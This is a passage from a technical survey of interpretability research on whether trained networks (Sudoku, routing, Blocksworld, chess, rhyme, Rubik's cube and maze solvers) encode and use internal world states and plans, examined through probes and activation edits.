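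The test is convincing because the second cell serves as a control on the same board. But it covers only the simplest kind of move. The program that wrote the training texts always filled cells with one possible digit before trying anything else, so training strongly rewarded detecting such cells. The study does not explain how the network guesses, how it handles digits that have only one remaining place in a row, or how the attention heads select what to read. All the results come from one network.

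### Routing solvers

A delivery map has no obvious equivalent of a row or a box, so researchers have to decide what a good solver should represent. In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied three transformers, AM, POMO and LEHD, which build a route one stop at a time. They tested them mainly on the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. AM and POMO process the map once, AM in three layers and POMO in six, and then choose stops with a small final component. LEHD uses six layers to process the remaining stops again before every choice.

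The probes received the activations for the current stop and a possible next stop, 128 numbers for each. One task was to predict the distance between the two stops. Another was to recognise short-sighted choices. For this task, the researchers compared the best route with one that always goes to the nearest stop, and found a point where the two routes diverge. The probe had to distinguish the best next stop from the nearest one at that point.

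Some probes also received the products of matching activations for the two stops, because the networks multiply such numbers. The table gives the results for 20 stops.

| Activations | Distance (R²) | Distance, with products (R²) | Short-sighted choices, with products (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM before its first layer | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| AM, last layer | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| POMO, last layer | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
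| LEHD, last layer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The top row serves as the comparison with raw input, since those activations are only a linear recoding of the coordinates. POMO's score of 0.79 is only 0.08 above what the coordinates alone give once the probe has the products. Coordinates determine distance exactly, so if the ceiling is taken to be 1, Garg's formula gives POMO only 28% of the available range, compared with 75% for AM and 80% for LEHD.

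Probes decoded distance best after the first layer and less well in later layers, but they became better at recognising short-sighted choices. In POMO, the distance score fell from 0.95 to 0.79 between the first and last layers, while the AUC for short-sighted choices rose from 0.74 to 0.86. A probe given only the distance recognised short-sighted choices with an AUC of 0.64, so distance explains some, but not most, of that result. The rest could come from knowledge of good routes or from something simpler, such as how crowded the map is around each stop.

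Zhang and colleagues also looked for constraints in a version of the problem where each customer has a demand and each vehicle a limited capacity. Probes predicted the combined demand of two customers with an R² of 0.95 in AM and 0.90 in LEHD. This is poor evidence of learning, because R² was already 1.00 before the first layer. A better test was to predict whether two customers belong on the same vehicle's route in a near-optimal solution. The AUC for this was 0.50 before the first layer and 0.84 in the last layer of both networks.

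The researchers looked for large, statistically significant probe weights to find out which activations hold the information. In LEHD, activations 31 and 97 were the most important for recognising short-sighted choices, both with 20 stops and with 100. In AM and POMO, which cope worse with larger maps, the most important activations mostly changed with the number of stops.

Changes to LEHD's last layer confirmed that activations 31 and 97 matter. With all 128 activations, its routes through 100 stops were 0.57% longer than the best known routes. Keeping only 31 and 97 increased this gap to 0.65%, while keeping only two others, chosen for comparison, increased it to 384%. Setting both 31 and 97 to zero increased the gap to 60%, although removing either one alone did little harm.

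The result is striking, but it is weaker evidence than it seems of how LEHD avoids short-sighted choices. After this layer, the network only has to turn each stop's activations into a single score, and one number per stop could be enough for that. The network compares routes in earlier layers, and the two activations show the resulting decision.

In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) consider the earlier probing mainly correlational. They trained probes on a different property, the stop that the network would choose several steps later. LEHD's activations contained information about several future stops, and strengthening that information for an alternative route made the network more likely to start on that route. AM and POMO seemed instead to follow a fixed geometric pattern. POMO sweeps clockwise around the map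 and AM anticlockwise, and both move repeatedly between its edge and its middle. The probes for short-sighted choices had not revealed this difference, because all three networks had similar scores on them.

### Using the activations for what-if questions

Delivery planners often need to know which stop to drop, or which link in a route would be worst to lose. Solving the problem again for every option gives the answer, but it is slow. In *Beyond Solving*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026) trained probes to rank the options from a routing network's activations, without changing the network. They used real road data from 80 cities, where the journey from A to B can differ from the journey back, and took the correct answers from a conventional solver.

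The table shows how often the best option was among the top five suggestions. The repair rule is a simple calculation that patches the route around the missing stop or link.

| Question | Repair rule | Raw input | Activations | Both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one of 100 stops | 65.5% | 30.9% | 69.8% | 69.6% |
| Drop one of 500 stops | 19.5% | 34.1% | 25.0% | 32.9% |
| Most important link, 100 stops | 20.7% | 27.9% | 25.8% | 29.7% |
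| Most important link, 500 stops | 20.9% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 46.0% |

For dropping one of 100 stops, probes using the activations scored more than twice as high as probes using the raw input, though the repair rule was better at identifying the single best stop. On the other three questions, the activations alone did worse than the raw input. Adding them to the raw input improved the answers about links, so they contain something that the probes could not easily extract from the raw input. Because these probes had hidden layers, the results don't show that the information is available in a linear form.

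A network can find better routes than another but have activations that are less useful to a probe. In a separate test on ordinary maps with 100 stops, LEHD's routes were within 0.6% of the best and AM's within 4.6%. Probes on AM ranked the best stop to drop in their top five 60% of the time, compared with 40% for probes on LEHD. Narad and colleagues attribute LEHD's low score to its light encoder, the part that processes the map before any route exists.

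### Information that is present but may not be used

A probe may find a property that the rest of the network does not use, such as one that was already in the input or is a by-product of another calculation. Elazar and colleagues tested this in language models in 2021 by removing the information that probes had found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that a probe's accuracy did not necessarily match how much the removal affected the model's performance.

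*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) examines a network that solves Sudoku and mazes by repeatedly revising a complete answer. Linear probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke the rule for its row, column or box, though this figure is hard to judge without knowing how many cells broke a rule. Removing the probes' directions from the activations did no more harm than removing random directions, whereas erasing the entire main set of activations at every step reduced the share of correct cells by 19 percentage points.

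A failed probe is also hard to interpret. The information may be in another layer or in a form that the probe can't read, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong property, as happened with black and white in Othello. Researchers who look for plans in Sokoban networks or for block positions in language models also have to choose which property to probe for.

Results from the two Sudoku networks seem to conflict on whether information that a probe can read affects the next move. The networks differ in design, and one study probed for digits already present while the other probed for broken rules. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited three related directions at once to represent another board, whereas Rodrigues and Kang deleted the directions that their probes had found. If a network stores the same information in several directions, deleting one of them may have little effect even when the network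 relies on that information.

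## Language models trained on plans: what they encode and what they output

Emami and colleagues took gemma2-9b-instruct, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, code and mathematics, and trained it further on written plans. They then tested whether models that write correct plans have also learned which facts hold partway through a plan and which actions are legal at that point.

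### Three kinds of training plan

The researchers produced the actions in the training texts in three ways:

- For *random walks*, they took a few random legal actions from some state and made the state they ended up in the goal.
- For *cycle-free walks*, they did the same but ruled out any action that led back to a state the walk had already visited.
- For *planner-made plans*, they ran Fast Downward, a widely used conventional planner whose plans are usually short.

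They added the cycle-free walks because ordinary random walks keep doubling back. An arm that moves at random often picks up a block and puts it straight down again, so the walks reach few states far from the start.

The plans covered Blocksworld with three to five blocks and a small version of Logistics, in which one aeroplane carries three or four packages between cities. Within each domain, the models trained on equal numbers of plans of each kind, about 22,000 for Blocksworld and 16,000 for Logistics. On 166 new problems, all the models reached the goal 97% to 100% of the time, averaged over three training runs.

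### Recognising legal actions

To test whether the models encoded the rules, the researchers stopped each plan at a random step and added each possible next action in turn, legal or not. At the start of the three-block problem, this would give eighteen texts, only two of which end in a legal action. The researchers then used linear probes to classify the added action as legal or illegal from the model's activations for that action. The probes' F1 reached about 1 by the middle layers, in both domains and after all three kinds of training, although the models' training plans contained no illegal actions.

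Probes for individual facts gave mixed results. In the models trained on random walks, a probe identified whether the arm was empty with perfect accuracy, but probes for on(x, y) did poorly. In Logistics, the hardest fact to decode was the location of a package. Emami and colleagues noticed that facts about a single object were easier to decode than facts about two. They also point out that the arm is empty about half the time, which gives the probe a balanced set of examples. By contrast, any particular block is rarely on any other particular block.

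These results seem to conflict. Unstacking C from A is legal only if C is on A, so a model whose activations separate legal from illegal unstacking must have some information about which block is on which. Perhaps the model computes how two blocks are related only when an action names them, and doesn't represent the full arrangement of the towers. A probe for on(B, C) would then fail on the activations for an action that involves only A. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the poor scores for on(x, y) result from how the model stores the information rather than from a lack of it.

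The main results compare the fine-tuned models with one another, not with the original gemma2, so they don't show how much of the ability to recognise legal actions came from training on plans. The original model had been trained on a great deal of code and may already have been able to match an action against a list of facts.

### Legal actions with almost no probability

The second test uses the probabilities the model gives to the same added actions. A plan passes only if every legal action has a higher average log probability per token than every illegal one. At the start of the three-block problem, "pick up B" would have to score higher than all sixteen illegal actions, even though it is a bad move.

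The table gives the Blocksworld results as percentages. The columns for six and ten blocks come from a later test on larger problems.

| Training plans | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | Ranking test passed, 3–5 blocks | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks | Plans with no illegal action, 6 blocks | Plans with no illegal action, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 58 |
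| Cycle-free walks | 99 | 36 | 53 | 0 | 53 | 4 |
| Planner-made | 100 | 9 | 59 | 6 | 64 | 10 |

The ranking test gave similar results in Logistics: the pass rate was 82% for models trained on random walks, 33% for those trained on cycle-free walks and 4% for those trained on planner-made plans. The models with the lowest pass rates still reached the goal about as often as the others, and their activations separated legal from illegal actions about as well.

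The way these models learn explains much of the difference. Training on next-token prediction pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training texts. Random walks eventually include every legal action. A planner usually picks the same action for the same state and goal, so the best imitation of it gives that action a probability near 1 and every other action, legal or not, a probability near 0. A model could therefore encode every rule of Blocksworld and still fail, just as a taxi model that encoded every street could do badly on the distinction test.

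Cycle-free walks cause a milder version of the same problem. In Blocksworld, the arm can always undo its last action, but a cycle-free walk never does this, so every step after the first excludes a legal action. Emami and colleagues suggest that this exclusion may explain the gap between the two kinds of walk.

The ranking test therefore mostly measures preference. A low score shows that the model's probabilities are a poor guide to which moves are legal, but it is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the rules. The probe's task is also easier, because it uses activations computed after the model has read the added action, while the model must assign a probability to each token before reading it.

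This problem was known from chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) gave a model the square of a piece about to move and checked how many of its top predictions were legal destinations. They warned that this test partly conflates knowledge of the board with strategy. To separate the two, they added the moving piece's type to some of the training moves, so that they could prompt the model with the letter for a knight and check whether it named the square of a knight that could move. After 200,000 training games, the model always did. A similar prompt for Blocksworld, asking which block is under C, would test the model's outputs without involving its choice of actions.

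To help models learn the rules, Emami and colleagues trained a further set on texts that included the full state after every action. The legality probes did no better, and the pass rates on the ranking test showed no consistent improvement. In Logistics, the share of goals reached by the models trained on walks fell to only 2% to 5%. More training plans largely reversed this drop, so the longer texts had probably just made the task harder to learn.

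### Six to ten blocks

The larger problems came from PlanBench, a standard set of planning tests for language models. The models trained on random walks had done best at ranking legal actions, but they reached no goals in problems with six or more blocks, although more than half of their plans contained no illegal action.

The other models' success rates also fell steeply. With eight blocks, the models trained on cycle-free walks reached 6% of goals and those trained on planner-made plans reached 14%. Results varied so much across the three training runs on planner-made plans that the small lead over the models trained on cycle-free walks means little.

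The legality probes still worked well on the larger problems for all the models, including those trained on random walks. But the probabilities that the random-walk models gave to legal actions fell sharply and no longer separated legal actions from illegal ones. So even when a probe could read legality from a model's activations, the model might still fail to rank legal actions above illegal ones or to produce a plan that reached the goal.

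Emami and colleagues conclude that models generally recover the world model better when their training plans cover many of the possible states. Their results are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. They introduced cycle-free walks because these cover more states than ordinary random walks, but the ordinary walks gave much better rankings. On larger problems, plans made by a planner did at least as well as cycle-free walks, although they covered fewer different goals.

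Two kinds of coverage in the training plans seem to matter. A model does better on the ranking test when its training plans show every legal action in a state, including pointless ones. Reaching distant goals probably depends on plans that show sustained progress, which random walks rarely do because they double back so often. Cycle-free walks provide some of each, which fits their middling rankings and their success with six blocks. The researchers did not vary the two separately, so this explanation is a guess.

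The kind of training data makes the same difference in Othello. When Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on championship games, its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% when they trained it on random games. Vafa and colleagues then tested both versions with detours like those in their taxi experiment. The version trained on random games still produced almost perfect games, while the championship version failed immediately.

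### Whether the output depends on what the probes find

Emami and colleagues did not test whether the information their probes found affects the model's choice of action, and they list this as a limitation. A natural test would be to edit the activations so that a legal action looks illegal and see whether the model becomes less likely to choose it. Similar edits to the Sudoku transformer changed its next move.

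High accuracy in ordinary tests may not show that a model has fully learned the rules of a game. For *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games, either random or played by people and chess programs. The models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. The models then faced an opponent that searched for legal moves that would provoke an illegal reply. The opponent succeeded in 97% of games against a model trained on ten million random games. Against one trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 38%, but this rose to 86% when the game began with sixty random moves.

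In chess, the model trained on human games was harder to trick even after a random opening, which complicates the idea that random training data is best. However, it was trained on more games, and the two tests used different openings. Balogh and Jelasity think the model looked reliable mainly because it kept steering the game towards familiar positions.

They also trained some models to predict all the legal moves at once, which removes the confusion between illegal moves and bad ones. These models were not reliable either, and many failed suddenly once a game ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in training.

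In another attack, the opponent chose moves that made a probe decode the board incorrectly. If the model relied on the board that the probe decodes, this should have been an effective way to cause illegal moves, but it was one of the weaker attacks. For models trained on the three largest datasets, more than 80% of the illegal moves it caused were also illegal on the decoded board, so the model made those moves even though its activations contained the information needed to rule them out.

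The researchers also compared the changes to the activations that would most improve the probe's answer with those that would most improve the predicted move, and found them almost unrelated. This suggests that the probe and the output use different parts of the activations, although the probes read only the last layer, where the network may already have finished using the board. In Othello, edits to earlier layers did change the predicted moves. It is still unknown whether the Blocksworld models use the legality information to choose actions or whether it is a by-product of reading them.

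### Early evidence of looking ahead

A model can know which actions are legal without having a plan. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether two older language models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, encoded future actions internally after training on short Blocksworld plans. The models only had to fill in blanks, such as which block to pick up or what to stack it on, and they were given the correct answers to all the earlier steps. They still completed just 61% and 63% of the hardest problems, which had six blocks and six steps. The researchers studied 400 problems that the models had solved.

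A linear probe on Llama-2's activations at the first step could predict the answer to the sixth step 51% of the time, and it was more accurate with activations from later steps. Men and colleagues took this as evidence that the model prepares some of its decisions in advance. But the prompt contains the goal, and the last block to move often goes to its goal position, so a probe might do fairly well using only information about the goal. To judge the evidence, one would need to know how accurate a probe could be from the prompt alone.

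They also hid the blocks named in all the earlier steps from the model's attention while it was choosing its sixth answer, then made one step visible again. In Vicuna, showing only the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24. They argued that a greedy model, which considers only the next action, would not benefit from such an early step.

The experiment shows that the model uses its history, which could mean either that it plans or that it keeps track of the state. The second action changed where a block was, and a greedy model also depends on where the blocks are. The crude policy for three blocks never looks ahead, but if it had to work out the current state from a list of past moves, it would fail if those moves were hidden.

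### Planning a few words ahead

Later work on ordinary text uses a stricter standard. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict the future outputs of a model that just writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning. They require an internal representation of a later word that has two effects:

- *Forward planning*: it causes the model to produce that word.
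- *Backward planning*: it causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

A model completing a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is" must write "an" rather than "a" if the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

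The researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of each layer's calculation as a small number of active features, many of them easy to interpret. The models had features for the upcoming word, such as "accountant". Turning these off made the correct "an" before it less likely. Strengthening them to five times their normal level corrected many mistakes, while strengthening random features did not help. The effect became much weaker when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so the feature for "accountant" works partly by activating others that favour "an". This is good evidence that the models plan, but only one word ahead.

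Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time; they normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the second line written after this change made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original second line had. The models usually began the second line with little planning and used the first line to find the rhyme near the end of the second.

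Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added it at the end of a new first line. This usually changed the rhyme of the second line. They then gave the model only the second line, without its final word, and had the model complete it. The model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the line's earlier words did lead towards that rhyme. In a separate test with questions, similar changes to the activations affected whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before its answer.

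The studies disagree partly because Maar and colleagues accept any measurable influence on the earlier words as evidence, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for a new line that suited the new rhyme better than the old one. Changing activations at the last word of the first line is also a problem, because it may only make the model treat "wing" as if it were "light". That would change the rhyme even if the model did not choose one until it had to write the rhyming word.

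Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, avoided this problem by also testing the line break that follows the rhyming word. In the largest models of three families, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. The researchers then replaced the activations there with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, it had almost no effect, although replacing the activations at the rhyming word usually worked. Most of these models therefore stored information about the rhyme at the line break without using it. The study used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest was very large.

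Maar and colleagues' results don't point to a single planning mechanism, although they call implicit planning universal. In Gemma2 9B, the model that Emami and colleagues fine-tuned, two attention heads carry much of the information about rhymes. When the model answers questions, those heads contribute little and a different one seems to matter. Hanna and Ameisen likewise conclude that models acquire "piecemeal planning abilities" as they grow, learning to plan first in contexts where planning is common and useful in their training text. A model that plans a rhyme may therefore be unable to plan a sequence of block moves, and training on plans could produce a separate mechanism for that or none.

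## Changing the represented state in cube and maze solvers

Emami and colleagues left open whether their Blocksworld models use the information about legal actions that the probes detected. To investigate this kind of question in networks that solve Rubik's cubes and mazes, researchers have edited the activations to represent a different state, then checked whether the network's next move suits that state.

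### Ways to intervene

Let *h* be the list of activations at some point in a network, and let *v* be a direction in it, such as the weights of a probe. There are four common kinds of intervention:

- *Adding a direction* replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where the number α sets the strength.
- *Removing a direction* subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *v*, so that a probe using *v* reads zero.
- *Patching* copies some of the activations from a run on another input into the current run.
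- *Ablation* replaces the output of a component with zero or with its average.

Suppose a probe finds a direction in a maze solver's activations for "the square to the right is open", and adding this direction makes the solver try to move right when a wall is there. The direction must then affect the rest of the network, so it cannot be an unused by-product. Researchers need to predict the specific move that the edit will cause, because a large enough edit in almost any direction will disrupt a network and change its moves.

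### Edits outside the normal range

Training prepares a network's later layers only for the region where activations fall in normal runs, and an edit can push activations outside that region. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle's edge, but patching the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues also measured three common intervention methods on real networks, and all three moved activations away from their normal distribution.

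This is harmless if, for example, the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and the edit adds a vector *v* with W*v* = 0. Then W(*h* + *v*) = W*h*, so the result stays the same. The edit is harmful if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that does nothing in normal runs. The network may then give the predicted answer through this pathway, and the experiment will seem to confirm the wrong mechanism.

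To test whether researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. One task used sentences such as "The king from Paris said that", where an edit succeeds if the model continues with "she" instead of "he". The pathways were inactive on every unedited test sentence. Liu and Chen switched them off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

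On the pronoun task, treating a greater distance from the nearest normal activations as a sign of a false success was worse than guessing, with an AUC between 0.21 and 0.46. A better check limits every later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. Its AUC was at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

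The problem gets worse when researchers search for an edit that works. For example, one popular method trains a direction to produce the expected answer. On the pronoun task, when the models contained the more detectable kind of pathway, those pathways produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the method's successes.

Hidden pathways may matter less in ordinary networks. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one method on a grammar task, though that method is designed to avoid the activations that carry the genuine signal. These figures don't count pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range.

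### Writing in a different cube

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve the 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's cubes. The smaller cube has 24 coloured squares. With one corner fixed, three faces can turn, each in three ways, so there are nine possible moves. An eight-layer transformer receives the colours of a scrambled cube and outputs moves one at a time. Its input never includes the colours after a move, so the network has to compute them if it uses them.

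The researchers compared three training schemes:

- *Moves only*: the network learns to predict the next move in shortest solutions.
- *Colours first*: the network sees random moves and learns to predict the colour of every square after each one. The researchers then remove the colour outputs and train the network on shortest solutions.
- *Both together*: the network learns to predict the next move and all the colours at once, using the same solutions as the moves-only network.

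They then trained 24 linear probes, one per square, for each layer and each step of the solution. Each probe has six directions, one per colour. On both cubes, the probes were more accurate for networks that had learned to predict colours. In a related experiment with less training, average accuracy on the 2×2×2 cube was 39% without colour training and 75% after five passes through an eighth of the available colour data. Random guessing would give 17%. On the 3×3×3 cube, accuracy without colour training was already 56%.

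If a network was trained to report the cube's colours, its representation of them is not an emergent model by the standards of Li and colleagues. A network trained both to report colours and to choose moves also may not use the colours for its moves, since it could represent them only to report them and choose moves in some other way. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the network uses the colours to choose moves by replacing the cube that its activations represent.

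For each test, they took a cube S at some point in its solution and randomly picked another cube T that was equally far from solved. They required that no good next move for S was also good for T. They then changed the activations to

h′ = ( I − Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ / ‖vᵢ‖² ) h + Σᵢ αᵢṽᵢ.

Here vᵢ is the probe direction for the colour of square *i* in S, and ṽᵢ is the direction for its colour in T. Both sums run over all 24 squares, and I is the identity matrix. The subtraction removes the part of *h* along each old colour's direction. The addition adds the new colours' directions, with each αᵢ raised until the probe scores the new colour above every other colour by a set margin. The researchers then rescaled the result to the original length of *h* so that the edit would not make the activations unusually large overall.

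The 24 directions must be at right angles to one another for the subtraction to remove the old colours exactly. For example, if two directions of length 1 are 60° apart and the activations have components of 1 and 0.5 along them, the subtraction leaves −0.25 and −0.5 instead of 0 and 0, because it twice removes the part that the directions share. The directions for a cube probably overlap, since the three stickers on a corner piece always move together. The addition partly corrects this error, because it continues until the probes output the new colours.

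The researchers edited the fifth to seventh of the eight layers, or the ninth to fifteenth of sixteen in the larger network for the 3×3×3 cube. They counted an edit as successful if the network's top move afterwards was a good move for T. The networks trained to predict colours had higher success rates than the network trained on moves only, both in 36,440 tests on the smaller cube and in tests on the larger one.

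Because S and T share no good moves, the network cannot succeed by making a move that was good for S. But at least one of the nine moves is good for T, so a network that moved at random after the edit would succeed at least 11% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues interpret the higher success rates as a sign that the networks trained on colours rely more on their representation of the cube. But the probes may have been more accurate for these networks, which would have made the edits more precise. The moves-only network might rely just as heavily on a representation that its probes captured poorly. The researchers also tried several margins and kept the one with the highest average success, which is a mild form of the searching that led to false successes in Liu and Chen's experiments.

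### Whether a better cube representation helps later training

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a better representation helps with reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts each cube eight times and receives a reward for each attempt that solves it. They split the training data in half and used the second half either for more of the original training or for reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of 3×3×3 test cubes that each network solved in at most three moves more than the shortest solution.

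| Training scheme | First half only | Both halves | First half, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| Colours first | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| Both together | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

Reinforcement learning added 2.2 percentage points for the moves-only network, 4.4 for the colours-first network and 3.9 for the network that learned both together. The colours-first network also learned from an extra set of random moves, so comparing the other two, which trained on the same solutions, is fairer. Learning colours still gave a large advantage in that comparison.

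On the 2×2×2 cube, reinforcement learning helped most with difficult positions. One network, which had used an eighth of its data for colour training, solved 16% of cubes nine moves from the goal before reinforcement learning and 64% after it. An eighth was also the best share when colour training and move training had to split the same data and training was long.

To measure how representation quality relates to the gain from reinforcement learning, the researchers trained 41 networks per cube that differed only in how much colour training they received. On the 2×2×2 cube, probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with the gain. The average gain was 0.6 points among the networks with the least accurate probes and 24 points among those with the most accurate.

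The evidence from the 3×3×3 cube is weaker. The correlation was 0.35, and it rose to 0.84 only when the researchers left out the seven networks with the lowest probe accuracy. They argue that those networks had large gains because they started from a low level. Among the rest, the average gain ranged only from about 5 to 6 points. Networks with more colour training also had more training overall, so the correlation does not prove that the representation caused the gains.

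Gupta and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other kinds of tasks, because both cubes belong to one artificial family with fixed rules and known intermediate states. They draw no conclusions about 2×2×2 cubes eleven moves from solved, because the test set has only four such cubes. They also suggest ways besides probes and edits to measure how much a network relies on its representation.

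### Switching maze connections on and off

The cube experiment starts with a property that the researchers chose, the colour of each square. Maze researchers also began with a property they had chosen. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to reconstruct most of a maze from a transformer's activations for a single token. On one set of 6×6 mazes, the transformer reached the target 99% of the time, but only 84% of its paths avoided going through walls. The researchers left interventions for later work.

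In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) carried out such interventions on two new transformers, called Stan and Terry. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%. The input lists the open connections between neighbouring squares in random order, followed by the start and the target. Each connection is written as a square, an arrow, another square and a semicolon.

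Some attention heads in the first layer gather each connection at its semicolon by copying information from the two squares listed just before it. Three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's do this. If the maze were coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's three heads would mostly copy the black squares and the other two mostly the white ones. Neighbouring squares always have opposite colours, so together the heads can pick up both ends of a connection.

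Spies and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It finds these features without labels, so the researchers used small decision trees to identify which features indicated each connection.

Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan also had a general feature shared by all connections. The general feature may explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks with probes failed, because editing along a single probe direction would also have changed it. In Stan, the features matched the attention heads. When the researchers replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average from mazes without that connection, the feature for that connection changed, mainly in the parts of the maze that the head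 handled.

To add a connection, the researchers set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had seen for it. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the network then followed the correct path for the altered maze. In one example, they added a connection between two squares separated by a wall, and Terry's path went through the wall. They tested 200 mazes for each connection. Adding connections worked better than removing them.

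For Stan, adding connections worked 35% of the time and removing them never worked. The failed removals are weak evidence about the features, because each test had to start with a maze that contained an additional connection. This made the input longer than any in training, and Stan could not solve such mazes even without an edit. But Stan could sometimes use an additional connection when the researchers wrote it into the activations instead of the text. Its difficulty with longer inputs therefore seems to come at least partly from how it encodes positions in the text, rather than from an inability to use more connections.

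The asymmetry in Terry needs another explanation. Spies and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Alternatively, later layers may still get the connection from the original list after one copy is removed. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Moving the cheese

Researchers edited the cube and maze transformers' representations of their surroundings. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited a network's representation of the goal's location. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse networks, which sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the familiar top-right corner. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and it receives the maze as an image.

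About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers inspected these grids and found eleven channels with high activations at the cheese's location. They replaced the activations in those channels with activations from other mazes and checked whether the mouse's preferred move changed at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the 11% should have been close to zero.

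A comparison with eleven other channels, picked at random, supports the same conclusion but suggests that the effect is modest. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, patching the cheese channels changed the move probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. Patching the random channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's location made little difference there.

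Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse without further training by changing a single activation out of 32,768. They set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the activation's position. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each reachable square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to it. On 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

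These scores are for a typical step, not the share of targets the mouse reached. At 0.695 per step, a mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move less than 3% of the time. The edits were less effective for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese outside these eleven channels.

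The experiment gives good evidence that part of the learned goal is a location that researchers can change without changing the skill of moving through the maze. It does not show that the whole goal is represented in one part of the network, because the attraction to the corner remains when the cheese signal changes and can still determine where the mouse goes.

The researchers also tried to change how strongly the mouse pursued the cheese. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a *cheese vector*. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Terry showed the opposite pattern, but the experiments are not quite comparable because Mini and colleagues were strengthening a signal that was already there.

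The cheese vector seems to represent where the cheese is rather than a general attraction to cheese. In most of the mazes the researchers examined closely, subtracting the vector had nearly the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

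## Finding and changing plans inside Sokoban and chess networks

The edits to cube and maze solvers changed what a network represents about the present, such as the colours of a cube or the location of the cheese, but a plan is about future moves. To look for a plan, researchers let the network finish a problem, record its moves, and check whether its earlier activations already encoded them.

### The DRC network

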